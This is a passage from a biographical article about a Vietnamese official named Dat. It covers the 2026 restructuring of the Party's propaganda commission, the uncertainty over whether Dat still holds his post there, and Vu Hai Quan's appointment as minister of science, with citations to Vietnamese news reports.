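Dat's post at the commission is just as uncertain. On 1 August 2026 the commission dropped mass mobilization from its name. Later that month it handed its mass mobilization work, and the staff who did it, to the Party committee of the Fatherland Front, the umbrella body for Vietnam's official mass organisations. Quyet said this continued the streamlining under Resolution 18 (Vũ, 2026, *Ban Tuyên giáo T.Ư bàn giao công tác dân vận*).

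Dat was not among the three officials who became deputy secretaries of the Front's Party committee on the day of the handover, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Các ông Phạm Tất Thắng, Nguyễn Quang Đức, Triệu Tài Vinh* (2026). One of the three was Pham Tat Thang, who had been the commission's standing deputy head in May, according to Vương's *Mr. Pham Tat Thang becomes Secretary of the Party Committee*. VietNamNet's *Ban Tuyên giáo Trung ương có thêm 2 Phó Trưởng Ban* (2026) reports that the commission gained two new deputy heads in September, Nguyen Van Chien and Bui Hoai Son. The Central Committee then issued a new decision on the commission's functions and structure, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định chức năng, nhiệm vụ, tổ chức bộ máy* (2026).

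These changes do not show whether Dat stayed, moved or retired. He turned 64 in August 2026, more than two years past the ordinary retirement age for men, so retirement would be unsurprising. The last confirmed date for him in office is 18 August 2025.

### Vu Hai Quan takes over the ministry

Hung led the merged ministry for a little over a year. On 8 April 2026 a newly elected National Assembly approved Vu Hai Quan as his successor, with all 481 participating deputies in favour (Phạm, *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister of Science*).

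Quan, a computer scientist born in 1974, had followed Dat before. He became a deputy head of VNU-HCM in October 2017, a few months into Dat's presidency, and took over as secretary of its Party committee in August 2020. In January 2021, two months after Dat left for Hanoi, Quan became president. His field is closer to the ministry's new priorities than Dat's. He did his doctorate at the University of Trento in Italy, and from 2009 he headed an AI laboratory at VNU-HCM's University of Science.

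Dat came to the ministry from outside, but Quan had time to learn the job, having joined as standing deputy minister in September 2025, seven months before the vote. Hung handed over to Quan at the ministry's headquarters on 9 April. Two of the four deputy ministers Hoang lists at the ceremony, Le Xuan Dinh and Hoang Minh, had also been deputies under Dat.
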